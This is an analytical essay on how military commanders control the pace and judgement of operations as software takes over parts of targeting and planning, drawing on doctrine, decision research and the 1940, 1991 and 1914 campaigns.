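# Human control of tempo and judgement in military decisions delegated to machines

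## What tempo, judgement and delegation mean in military command

Military command is an officer's authority over subordinates in war and responsibility for what they do. Much of the work concerns timing, including when to attack, how hard to press and when to stop. Commanders also decide what is worth attacking, and sometimes they hold back from an attack that the law would allow. For most of history, a staff helped them make these decisions by gathering reports and drawing up plans. Since the late 2010s, armed forces have handed growing parts of that staff work to software. Some programs pick out possible targets in drone video and satellite images. Others rank the targets or draft plans for attacking them, and they work faster than people can check.

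Writers disagree about whether this improves command. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, argued that differences in the capability and speed of decision-making will be decisive between armed forces. By contrast, the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at the US Army's academy at West Point, warned that "Speed absent judgment creates strategic risk." The two claims are hard to compare because "speed" and "judgement" each have several meanings.

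### Tempo and speed

The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-0* (2019), a manual of basic doctrine since replaced by *ADP 3-0 Operations* (2025), defines tempo as the "relative speed and rhythm" of a force's actions over time, measured against the enemy. "Relative" means that the enemy's pace counts as much as one's own. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1-3 Tactics* (1997) illustrates this with the Falklands war of 1982. British troops moved slowly over difficult ground in terrible weather, with much of their equipment on their backs. They still had the advantage in speed because the Argentine forces hardly moved once they had taken up their positions.

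"Rhythm" means that the pace varies. A force burns more energy and supplies at high tempo, so the U.S. Army tells commanders to speed up and slow down during an operation. Its manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) describes the right pace for an attack as faster than the enemy's, but slow enough for the force to sustain until it achieves its objectives. An attacker who exceeds the sustainable pace reaches the culminating point, where the force can no longer continue the attack and must defend or halt.

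A commander who orders an operational pause to refuel, regroup or reconsider is controlling tempo, while one whose tanks have run out of fuel has lost control of it, although the two halts may look the same from the air.

The U.S. Marine Corps puts more emphasis on speed. Its main statement of doctrine, *MCDP 1 Warfighting*, equates tempo with "the consistent ability to operate quickly", and the chapter on speed in *Tactics* tells officers to feel guilty when they are idle. But the same chapter describes timing as knowing when to act and when not to. Its example is a defender who counterattacks too early and only pushes the enemy back, when waiting a little longer would have cut them off. *Warfighting* also counts a "nervy, calculating patience" as a form of boldness.

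Waiting can also be a mistake. Meilinger (2017), in *Time in War*, recounts how Napoleon held back part of his army at Borodino in 1812, telling an aide that his battle would begin in two hours. By then the battle was already decided, and the Russian army survived to fight again. Douglas MacArthur also waited in Korea in 1950. His landing force for the port of Inchon would not be ready before mid-September, and by October it would be too late for the troops penned in at Pusan. The tides at Inchon allowed landings for only about three hours at a time. He landed on 15 September and broke the North Korean advance. Both men had the power to wait, but MacArthur had read his situation better, so control of tempo depends on judgement from the start.

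### The OODA loop

The best-known theory of pace in war comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who studied why smaller forces beat larger ones. He described decision-making as a cycle of four steps, known by their initials as the OODA loop. A fighter *observes* what is happening, *orients* by making sense of it using experience, training and expectations, *decides* what to do, and *acts*. The action changes the situation, and the fighter observes again. A side that runs through the cycle well enough can change the situation while the enemy is still reacting to the previous one, which Boyd called getting inside the opponent's loop.

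Boyd's own material does not support the common summary of his idea, that "the shorter OODA loop always wins" (INFORMS, 2010). The Marine Corps introduces him using, as one example, air combat over Korea, where American F-86 pilots shot down many more MiG-15s than they lost F-86s. (The Marine Corps puts the ratio at about 10 to 1; later estimates are a good deal lower.) The MiG climbed and accelerated faster, but the F-86 had hydraulic controls that let it switch between manoeuvres more quickly and a bubble canopy that let the pilot see more. So part of the American advantage was understanding a changing fight sooner.

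Boyd's last version of the theory, a 1995 set of slides called *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, puts orientation at the centre of the diagram. Arrows run from it back to observation, because what people expect governs what they notice. Another arrow runs from it straight to action and skips the decision step, because a practised person often acts without deliberate choice. If the orientation is wrong, a faster cycle only produces wrong actions sooner.

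The essay *Speed versus Quickness* describes an invented contest in which side B has the faster decision cycle, but side A can follow how B understands the situation and B cannot do the same to A. A can then set the pace and push B towards confusion. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* argues that uncertainty alone makes an opponent orient more slowly and decide worse. A commander can therefore gain tempo by confusing the enemy as well as by acting faster.

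The essay holds that Boyd would credit A with the quicker loop because A controlled the pace. If that is what "quicker" means, then "the quicker side gains the initiative" is close to true by definition. The historian Michael Hankins has complained that the loop is vague enough for both admirers and critics to find what they want in it. The loop works better as a description of where decisions go wrong than as a prediction of who will win.

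Boyd's 1987 briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control*, starts from a string of American failures, among them the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. Boyd complained that the armed forces had responded with more sensors, communications and computers. His practical conclusion, as Spinuzzi (2015) recounts, was to emphasise instead "the implicit nature of human beings", meaning the shared understanding that lets people act together without spelling everything out. Polk, in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, found that most of the services adopted Boyd's four steps as a convenient picture of command, and that only the Marine Corps accepted the fuller theory.

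### What an experienced commander's judgement consists of

Long before Boyd, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described quick and accurate orientation in *On War* (1832). He called it *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance", and meant the ability to recognise at once a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long reflection. He paired it with determination, the courage to act on that truth when everything around it is uncertain. He did not explain where *coup d'oeil* comes from.

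The psychologist Gary Klein offered an explanation in the 1980s. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. The commanders had usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. Klein called the process recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, and so has a sense of which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do about it. The commander then imagines carrying out the usual action. If it would work, the commander orders it. If it would nearly work, the commander adjusts it, and considers another option only if it would fail.

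One of Klein's cases shows how the same skill can lead a commander to stop. A lieutenant led his crew into a house with what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He had noticed that the signs did not fit a small kitchen fire.

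Daniel Kahneman started with much less faith in experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had helped to pick officer candidates by watching them solve problems in groups. The assessors' forecasts turned out to be hardly better than guesses, yet the assessors stayed confident in them even after seeing the results. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein wrote a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can see predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence does not indicate whether either condition is met.

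War meets these conditions only for some tasks. Kahneman and Klein classed it with poker, as an activity full of chance in which good moves still reliably improve the odds. They also observed that a professional may have real expertise in some tasks and none in others that feel the same. An artillery officer sees within a minute where the shells landed. A battalion commander who has run dozens of exercises knows how long it takes to refuel and what ground will slow the vehicles down. But few generals have to guess more than once or twice in a career whether an enemy government will give in after a week of bombing. The enemy is trying hard to be unpredictable, and the answer may take years to arrive and still be arguable. Exercises provide practice, but commanders can learn from them only the regularities that the designers put in. So a commander's intuition is probably most reliable for tactical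 details and least reliable for the decisions with the largest consequences.

None of this favours people over machines in general. Kahneman and Klein noted that simple statistical rules often beat experts where the signs are weak, because a rule applies those signs more consistently than a tired person does. Software that spots vehicles in images also learns from thousands of examples labelled with the right answers, which few officers ever get. Like an officer's judgement, though, it is less reliable when those examples come from a different war.

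### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 paper in *International Security* by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, draws the line between human and machine work differently. It treats a decision as a combination of data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information about the present or the future, such as whether the lorry in a picture carries a missile or where it will be in an hour. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheaper, demand for the other ingredients rises. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this reasoning to machine learning, which makes prediction easier, and conclude that artificial intelligence makes human beings more important in war.

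Textbook decision theory makes the distinction clearer. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a building holds an enemy command post as *p*. If *B* is the value of destroying a real command post and *C* is the harm of hitting a building full of families by mistake, then on this crude account an attack makes sense only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the harm equals the gain, *p* must be above 50 per cent, and if the harm is nine times the gain, *p* must be above 90 per cent. Better sensors can improve *p*, but they can't determine how *B* compares with *C*, which somebody has to decide.

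Goldfarb and Lindsay thought that some decisions can be left to machines. They expected automation to work where data are good and everyone agrees on the aim, as in much of supply and maintenance. Where the data are good but the aims are contested, they recommended that people and machines share the task. They worried most about cases with a clear aim but poor data, where commanders will be tempted to automate too early. They added that an enemy will spoil the data on purpose, so wars that use more artificial intelligence may be slow and confusing.

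Goldfarb and Lindsay showed why judgement ought to matter more, but their argument has a gap, because judgement can become more valuable while people exercise less of it. A person who sets the confidence threshold, or decides what counts as a "military building" in the training data, has already made part of the judgement months earlier, perhaps without noticing. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the result for commanders: the software picks which options reach them, and nobody weighs the ones it filters out. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, sees a similar danger in planning staffs. He argues that when a program can produce fluent and plausible plans at will, headquarters run short of the willingness to reject them. Whether officers will have the time and the nerve to exercise judgement depends on how armed forces organise the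 work.

### The attacker's legal duties and the freedom to hold back

Some of the judgement in command is a legal duty. The fullest statement of that duty is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States never ratified, though it accepts many of the core rules as binding custom. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A court would judge proportionality by what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time. No formula determines how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so lawyers usually rely on the judgement of a reasonable commander.

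Taking precautions is the most practical of these duties and the one that pace affects most directly. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. These steps take time, so what is "feasible" depends on how much time is available. The treaty does not settle whether commanders may cite a shortage of time that their own choice of tempo created.

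Besides these duties, commanders have the freedom to spare a lawful target, because the law forbids some attacks but does not require the others. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had the right to shoot but did not, because a man in that state no longer looked to him like a "Fascist". Commanders also spare lawful targets out of concern for a future peace or an ally's opinion, or because they sense that something is wrong. They write some of this restraint into rules of engagement that are stricter than the law. Restraint is hard to delegate to a machine in cases nobody foresaw, because the target has already passed every written test.

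### One target, from nomination to assessment

American joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Imagine a warehouse that may hold rockets.

The cycle begins with the commander's objectives, such as halving the enemy's rocket fire within a week, and guidance about which risks to accept. Both depend almost entirely on judgement, which no prediction can replace.

The next step is target development. An analyst or a program detects lorries visiting the warehouse at night and connects them with rocket launches nearby. This leads to a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack. Intelligence staff then vet the target by checking that the information is accurate and current, including whether the lorries still come and whether anyone has moved in since the last picture. During validation, planners and lawyers ask whether the warehouse is a lawful target and whether destroying it would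 serve the objective. Armed forces can delegate most of the finding and nominating to software. Software can also help with vetting, for instance by flagging old images, but a program that vets its own nominations using the same data adds little protection.

In the third phase, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the damage, including the likely number of civilian casualties. Much of this is calculation, which computers have done for years. A commander with the necessary authority then approves or rejects the target, sets its priority and assigns aircraft or artillery. The proportionality judgement should be made at this point at the latest. The protocol places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which assumes that people make these decisions.

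The fifth phase covers planning the mission and carrying it out. The crew should confirm that the warehouse is still what the file describes, and they have the last chance to turn back. Assessment, the final phase, covers whether the weapon hit, what it destroyed and whether to attack again. A program can compare images from before and after the strike, but it cannot count the people under a collapsed roof. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that the data systems behind the decision also supply the evidence of its success, so an error in them may never come to light.

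The whole cycle may take days for a fixed target such as a warehouse. For a moving launcher, crews cut it to minutes by using a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

A human in the loop must approve before the machine can act. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. The practical difference shows when the person is busy, confused or out of contact: in the first arrangement silence means no attack, and in the second it means an attack. But neither phrase says which step the person controls, how long they have, or what they can see. An officer may approve every strike and still have had no part in finding, vetting or ranking the targets. Annett and Giordano describe this as a drift from decision-maker to supervisor, in which the officer keeps the authority while the tempo eats the time for reflection. Perry World House's *AI on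 the Frontline* adds that authority may scatter among operators who act on the software's prompts. (The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not demand a human in the loop.)

People who supervise machines can trust them too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, while algorithm aversion is rejecting that advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own view. An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation is not necessarily showing automation bias, because the recommendations may be good. To tell, we would need to know how often the machine was right, and in war that figure is seldom public.

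Any decision that commanders share with machines therefore raises two questions, who sets the pace and who does the judging, and the answers can differ. A president may control the timing of a crisis while knowing very little about what the forces at sea are doing, and an officer may sign every strike order in a campaign whose speed depends on how fast a program finds targets. Human control of pace depends on whether anyone could have slowed or stopped the operation before events forced them to, and human control of judgement depends on whether the person who approved an attack had the time and information to refuse it.

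## How commanders set the pace of battle in France in 1940 and Iraq in 1991

Military writers often pair the German invasion of France in 1940 with the American-led campaign against Iraq in 1991 as models of speed. Darren Huxley, in an essay for the Australian defence journal The Forge, describes both as campaigns fought at a pace the enemy could not handle. But in both campaigns senior commanders also ordered famous halts, stopping tanks that could have gone on, and much of an enemy army got away. The German staffs kept war diaries and several of the American generals wrote memoirs, so historians can trace who gave each order and why.

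### How the Germans outran the French command

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Army Group B, under Fedor von Bock, invaded Holland and Belgium. The French and British expected the main attack there and moved their best troops north to meet it. Army Group A, under Gerd von Rundstedt, sent most of the German tanks through the Ardennes forest further south. The tanks began crossing the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel coast behind the Allied armies a week later.

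The Germans had neither more tanks than their enemies nor better ones, as Pöhlmann points out in *Hitler's Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*, so tank strength does not explain the pace of their advance. But German tanks carried radios, which many French tanks lacked, and German officers had trained in *Auftragstaktik*, a style of command in which the superior sets the aim and the subordinate chooses how to achieve it. Heinz Guderian, who commanded the tank corps at Sedan, led from near the front and could act on an opening as soon as he saw it.

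The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, worked from a fortress outside Paris that had no radio. At Sedan on the evening of 13 May, General Pierre Lafontaine received the corps reserve for a counter-attack. He waited for a written order, and his troops did not move until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing the river. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes another French commander who took the news of the crossing calmly because he expected the reserve to strike at any moment.

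The orders were no better ten days later, on 23 May, which the British official history covers in its chapter *The Canal Line*. On 22 May Allied leaders had agreed in Paris that eight divisions would attack southwards the next day to rejoin the main French army. On the morning of the 23rd Lord Gort, the commander of the British Expeditionary Force, still had no orders for the attack. A French general came to his command post and agreed to a smaller attack on the 26th, but felt he had to ask his superiors before deciding. In the afternoon an order arrived from Gamelin's successor, Maxime Weygand, calling for defences around Boulogne, which German tanks had already surrounded. Weygand also told Winston Churchill that French troops had retaken Amiens, when they had not even reached the river it stands on. Faster messengers would have helped only a little, because Weygand's picture of the battle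 was largely false.

Accounts differ on how far the Germans planned the pace of their 1940 advance. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the English edition of the official German history of the campaign, Karl-Heinz Frieser argued that both sides had sound plans and that the result depended on how commanders carried them out amid confusion and accident. According to HistoryNet's review of the book, he held that nobody had planned a lightning war and that most German staff officers expected a repeat of the First World War. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* objects that luck rarely favours one side so consistently. It argues that Guderian did what German training had taught him when he broke out of Sedan against instructions, so the speed came from doctrine even if no one could have calculated it in advance.

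The German army had prepared its officers to seize openings, but its most senior commanders did not know how fast their forces would advance as a result, and the speed alarmed some of them.

### Kleist tries to stop Guderian

Ewald von Kleist commanded the group of tank corps that included Guderian's. On the night of 15 May he told Guderian to halt and secure the ground already won west of the Meuse. After a heated argument he allowed another 24 hours, and Guderian used them to advance about 80 kilometres, according to Weapons and Warfare. On 17 May Kleist reprimanded him for going too far too fast, and Guderian resigned. Rundstedt and another general, Wilhelm List, talked him out of it that evening, according to WW2 Weapons' *Diary May 17, 1940*.

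List's compromise allowed Guderian to send out "strong fighting reconnaissance patrols" so long as his headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian treated this as permission to resume the advance. He left the headquarters in place and went forward to a series of temporary command posts. He later wrote that he had a telephone wire laid to the first of them so that his superiors' radio monitors could not pick up his orders.

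Kleist was passing on his superiors' worry. The tanks had outrun their infantry, and Rundstedt and Hitler feared a French attack on the long southern flank. Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, noted in his diary that Hitler was frightened by his own success. The danger was real in principle, and that same day, 17 May, a French colonel, Charles de Gaulle, attacked the flank at Montcornet. He had about 150 tanks, some of which lacked radios or gunsights, according to Chemins de mémoire. The Germans beat him off, but a better-organised French army might have proved Kleist right.

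### The halt before Dunkirk

By 23 May Rundstedt's leading troops were closer to Dunkirk than most of the British army was. The Canal Line, a chain of canals and rivers running inland from the coast, stood in their way. That evening Rundstedt approved a halt for the next day, so that the Fourth Army, which contained all his tanks, could close up behind the canals.

The British official history sets out Gerd von Rundstedt's reasons for the halt, drawn from German war diaries, in another chapter, *The Planning and Conduct of the German Campaign*. His ten armoured divisions were scattered between the Somme and Calais. He had reports of French divisions moving towards his southern flank, and he would not feel sure of that flank before 26 May. A small British counter-attack near Arras on 21 May had gained little ground but had unsettled several German commanders. Kleist reported that his tank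 strength was down by half, which *The Halt Order* considers too pessimistic. Günther von Kluge, the Fourth Army's commander, said his troops would be glad of a chance to close up.

Rundstedt and Kluge had both fought in the First World War. In 1914 gaps had opened between the German armies as they neared the Marne, and, as Meilinger recounts, the French and British hurried to exploit them. International Business Times' *Dunkirk 75th anniversary* reports that the two generals feared another such reversal. Rundstedt also saw no need to hurry, because he thought the Allies in the north would be finished within days and he wanted his tanks fit for the coming offensive against the rest of France. Halder pictured Rundstedt's force as an anvil and Bock's as the hammer, but Bock was busy trying to split the Belgians from the British and was in no hurry to take on that role.

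The army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, disagreed with the halt. He ordered the encirclement to continue and transferred the Fourth Army to Bock from the evening of 24 May. Halder thought the transfer a mistake and let the order go out without his signature. Hitler had learned of both decisions when he visited Rundstedt earlier that day. He endorsed the halt and cancelled the transfer without consulting Brauchitsch. Very early on the 25th, army headquarters authorised the tanks to cross the canals anyway, but Rundstedt ignored the authorisation. When Brauchitsch appealed, Hitler said he was against an advance but left the choice to Rundstedt, who kept the tanks resting. Hitler ended the halt on the 26th because Bock's attack was going slowly. By then Rundstedt had stopped expecting a counter-attack and was discussing how to resume the advance.

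Guderian's memoir nevertheless lists the episode in its contents as Hitler's disastrous halt order (Guderian (1960), in *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten*), and other German generals also blamed Hitler after the war. Hitler's own excuse was that he had meant to spare the British, which the historian Ian Kershaw told the broadcaster Laurence Rees was a later invention. Defence-in-Depth's *The Dunkirk Evacuation and the German Halt Order* (2016) adds two objections to Hitler's account: a quarter of a million British prisoners would have been far more useful in bargaining than a gesture of mercy, and Bock's armies and the German air force kept attacking throughout.

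Frieser's explanation is that Hitler wanted to assert his authority over the generals. Star Tribune's *Why did the Germans hold off at Dunkirk?* gives a similar explanation and notes that officers had been making the largest decisions without telling him. The record only partly supports this. Rundstedt had ordered the halt before Hitler knew of it, and a leader determined to take control would be unlikely to leave the next decision to a general, unless he wanted to humiliate Brauchitsch by favouring one of Brauchitsch's subordinates. Robert Citino, another historian whom Rees interviewed, called it "a kind of perfect storm of hesitancy" shared by Hitler, the staff and some field commanders. That description seems to fit the diaries best. The halt suited several people for different reasons, and those who opposed it lacked either authority or influence with Hitler.

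The Allies evacuated 338,226 troops from Dunkirk, and Defence-in-Depth considers it very doubtful that they could have done so if the German tanks had not paused. The official history disagrees, and attributes the escape to Allied fighting skill and German failures, such as bombing Ostend more heavily than Dunkirk. But its chapter on the Canal Line weakens that conclusion. On 23 May one improvised force was holding about 40 miles of the line. The British had sent one gun to each of seven crossings, and by nightfall the Germans had taken the crossings from St Omer to Robecq. Gort used the following days to bring up proper divisions. If the German tanks had pressed on at once, they would probably have met little resistance until they were near Dunkirk. It is less certain that they could then have taken the town, because it stood among floods and waterways, and Guderian and Kleist both advised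 against using tanks there once they had seen the ground.

Rundstedt wrongly assumed that an army trapped against the sea could do nothing with three extra days. The British Admiralty was hardly more optimistic, and at first expected to rescue 45,000 men at most.

### Schwarzkopf brings the attack forward and Franks pauses

In 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the coalition that was to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. His ground attack began at 4 a.m. on 24 February, after more than five weeks of bombing. The plan depended on the timing of two attacks. US Marines and Arab troops would advance straight into Kuwait and hold the Iraqi army in place. A day later VII Corps, with some 146,000 soldiers and most of the heavy tanks, would swing through the desert to the west and destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, before it could leave.

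The Marines broke through the minefields within hours, and Iraqi soldiers surrendered in large numbers. Word reached Schwarzkopf's headquarters in Riyadh that the Iraqis had blown up Kuwait City's desalination plant, which he took as a sign that they were about to withdraw. If they left early, VII Corps would be too late to cut off their retreat, so he brought its attack forward by about 15 hours, from dawn on the 25th to 3 p.m. on the 24th.

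That left Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, who commanded the corps, with less than three hours of daylight. His engineers were still clearing lanes through mines and trenches, and a British armoured division and long columns of fuel lorries had to pass through them. Franks stopped most large movements until morning because he feared that units would shoot at each other in the dark and he wanted his divisions to reach the Republican Guard together. John Yeosock, the army commander between Franks and Schwarzkopf, accepted the pause. The next morning, Schwarzkopf was furious at how little the corps had moved and pressed Yeosock to speed it up.

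The quarrel continued in print. Schwarzkopf's 1992 memoir portrayed Franks as slow and over-cautious. Franks replied in *Into the Storm* (1997), written with Tom Clancy, that headquarters in Riyadh had only late and incomplete information about where his units were. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, in *The Generals' War* (1995), put much of the blame on the plan. They argued that the Marines advanced so quickly that they pushed the Iraqis out of Kuwait instead of holding them there as planned.

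Franks's fear of friendly fire was justified. Of the 148 Americans killed in action during the war, 35 were killed by their own side, some of them when VII Corps did fight at night two days later. But without the first night's pause, the corps would have been half a day further on, and nearer the roads north, when Baghdad ordered a withdrawal from Kuwait on the night of 25 February. Several Republican Guard divisions stayed to fight a rearguard action and lost heavily. It is hard to show that the pause decided how many of the others escaped, and the ceasefire probably mattered more.

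### The ceasefire at 100 hours

By 27 February Kuwait was free. American aircraft had spent two nights bombing columns of Iraqi vehicles on the road from Kuwait City towards Basra, and the first pictures and pilots' accounts were reaching the public. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and President George H. W. Bush's senior military adviser, was uneasy. The Iraqi army was beaten and trying to go home, and he did not want American forces to seem to be killing for its own sake. Soldiers who retreat without surrendering remain lawful targets, so this was the freedom to hold back, exercised at the top of the chain of command. (Reporters who reached the road found well over a thousand wrecked vehicles but fewer bodies than they had expected, since many of the drivers had fled into the desert.)

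There were also political reasons to end the war early. The United Nations had authorised the coalition to free Kuwait, and the coalition's Arab members had not agreed to destroy the Iraqi state. Officials in Washington worried that a collapsed Iraq would leave Iran dominant in the Gulf. Schwarzkopf told a televised briefing that day that the gate was closed on the Iraqi army. He had hoped for one more day of fighting, but when Powell telephoned from the White House to ask whether he could accept an earlier end, he consulted his commanders and raised no objection.

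Bush announced that the offensive would end at midnight in Washington, which was 8 a.m. on 28 February in the Gulf. That time was chosen so that the offensive would last exactly 100 hours. Commanders in the field had first heard that it would end at 5 a.m., and some units that had already stopped shooting had to start again.

The Iraqi escape route was open. Part of the Republican Guard had already crossed to the north or was still holding a pocket around Basra, and American analysts later estimated that some 800 Iraqi tanks had escaped, including several hundred of the Guard's best. Bush's directive for the war had listed breaking the Guard as a fighting force among its aims. In March, Iraqis in the south and the Kurdish north rose against Saddam Hussein, and troops that had survived the war helped to crush them, killing tens of thousands. The decision to stop early had spared beaten soldiers,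 but it had also left the government with equipment that it used against its own people. The early stop was only one cause of the rebels' defeat. Saddam also had forces that had never been in Kuwait, and at the ceasefire talks on 3 March Schwarzkopf agreed to let the Iraqis fly helicopters, which they then used against the rebels.

### The levers of tempo

Huxley's essay in The Forge is about a board game based on the battle of Kursk in 1943. Each turn, both players secretly choose whether to pause, reposition, deploy or engage. A player who pauses receives extra replacements for worn-out units, while one who attacks gives up some replacements. Real commanders face the same trade-off but have clumsier ways of managing it. According to the Australian doctrine that Huxley quotes, pauses are sometimes unavoidable but "risk surrendering the initiative".

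| Lever | France, May 1940 | Iraq and Kuwait, February 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Rundstedt regarded the northern battle as nearly won and saved his tanks for the south. | Freeing Kuwait argued for stopping on 27 February; breaking the Republican Guard argued for going on. |
| Halt lines | The Canal Line gave Rundstedt an obvious place to close up and defend. | Ground commanders set the line beyond which aircraft could bomb freely so far forward that, as airmen later complained, it protected retreating Iraqis. |
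| Reserves | Rundstedt waited for infantry to take over the defence of the Somme. | Schwarzkopf kept the 1st Cavalry Division in reserve until 26 February, though Franks wanted it sooner. |
| Supply | Aircraft flew fuel to the leading tanks, and the army planned a forward repair base with 2,000 workers. | Tanks needed fuel several times a day, and the lorries had to follow them through lanes in the minefields. |
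| Timing of orders | Hitler endorsed the halt some 18 hours after Rundstedt ordered it. | Schwarzkopf advanced the main attack by 15 hours; Washington moved the ceasefire by three. |
| Discretion | List's permission for "reconnaissance" let Guderian resume his advance. | Franks could pause overnight with only Yeosock's agreement. |

The last means of setting the pace, how much discretion a superior gives subordinates, affects all the others. Subordinates with wide discretion act faster because they need not wait for permission, but their superior loses some of the power to stop them. Kleist had this trouble with Guderian in 1940. In 1991, Franks used the same freedom to move more slowly than Schwarzkopf wanted.

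### The case against nostalgia

These campaigns offer little evidence that commanders were good at controlling pace before software began to encroach on that role. Rundstedt halted when he should probably have gone on, and Schwarzkopf announced that the Iraqi escape route was closed when it was still open. Even the most senior commanders had poor information. Brauchitsch based his decisions of 24 May 1940 on a map that was wrong in several respects. In 1991 Schwarzkopf chose the airfield at Safwan for the ceasefire talks, believing that VII Corps had taken the road junction there, and then learned that Iraqi troops still held the place.

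Disobedience was also common, and it did not always do harm. Bock had orders to concentrate his attack in the south, but he attacked where the Belgian and British lines met. Halder called this a "private battle", but it broke the Belgian front and eventually led to Belgium's surrender. If the German army had enforced every instruction, it would have advanced more slowly in mid-May. It might also have crossed the canals on 25 May, when Rundstedt ignored permission to do so.

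Practical obstacles caused much of the delay that now looks like deliberation. Worn-out tanks, fuel lorries in narrow lanes and nightfall would have caused some delay whatever commanders decided. This did give them time to reconsider, and over three days in May 1940 Brauchitsch argued his case twice and Hitler changed his mind. But extra time did not guarantee better decisions, and the French command's many delays did not improve its judgement.

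Better machines would have helped with prediction. With accurate vehicle tracking, Powell and Bush could have known on 27 February how many tanks were still getting away. They would then have faced the harder decision of whether to keep killing retreating men to destroy equipment that Saddam might use later. Nobody in the Oval Office that afternoon knew he would use it against Iraqis within days.

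## How leaders lost and kept control of pace in 1914 and 1962

In July 1914 and October 1962, heads of state tried to slow events down before a war had started, whereas the halts of 1940 and 1991 came in the middle of campaigns. Their armed forces were already moving under orders that others had written. The attempts of 1914 came late and failed. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over nuclear missiles in Cuba without a war, although on the worst day of the crisis neither government knew what all of its own forces were doing.

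### Mobilisation by railway

In 1914 the big continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform. To go to war, a government called up its reservists, equipped them at depots and sent them by rail to the frontier. An army that finished first could attack while the other was still unloading. German planners wrote a military timetable for mobilization and reviewed it every year, according to *Railroads Mobilization*. It used standard trains, with goods wagons that each held up to 40 men or eight horses. *Railroads During Mobilization* reports that 563 trains a day crossed the Rhine in August 1914, at about 30 kilometres an hour.

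A timetable like this fixes the order of events as well as their speed. Each train needs an engine, a crew, a free stretch of track and a platform at the far end, and its empty wagons must return in time for the next load. If someone holds up one train, the trains behind it wait too, and regiments arrive without their guns or their food. The destinations are part of the schedule, so whoever draws it up also decides which enemy the army will fight first.

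For Germany that enemy was France. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, describes the plan that Alfred von Schlieffen left to Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, his successor as chief of the General Staff. The German armies would march round the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army in about forty days and then turn on Russia. Moltke decided not to invade the Netherlands, which squeezed his right wing into a narrow gap near the Belgian fortress of Liège, so he planned to seize Liège by surprise in the first days. German mobilisation therefore led straight into the invasion of a neutral country, while the Russian and French armies could mobilise and then wait behind their own frontiers. In 1913 Moltke also dropped the staff's alternative plan for sending the main army east, which left Germany with no plan for fighting Russia without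 attacking France first.

Germany's civilian leaders had approved the war plans and so, as Stein notes, submitted to the generals voluntarily, but they do not seem to have known all the details. Moltke kept the Liège attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently heard of it only on 31 July 1914. Few officers anywhere had much reason to plan for waiting. Van Evera (1984) describes a widespread belief that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short, even though the machine gun and barbed wire were making defence much stronger.

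### The Kaiser asks Moltke to turn the army east

The crisis began when a Bosnian Serb murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, Russia backed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. At 5 p.m. on 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise.

*Erinnerungen* (Moltke, 1922), the papers that Moltke's widow published after his death, describes how a message recalled him to the palace as he was returning to his office. Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, had telegraphed that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would keep France out of the war. The Kaiser was delighted and said that they would simply march east with the whole army. Moltke replied that this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He said that the plan took a full year's laborious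 work and could not change once it was settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men with nothing to eat. The Kaiser answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer!"

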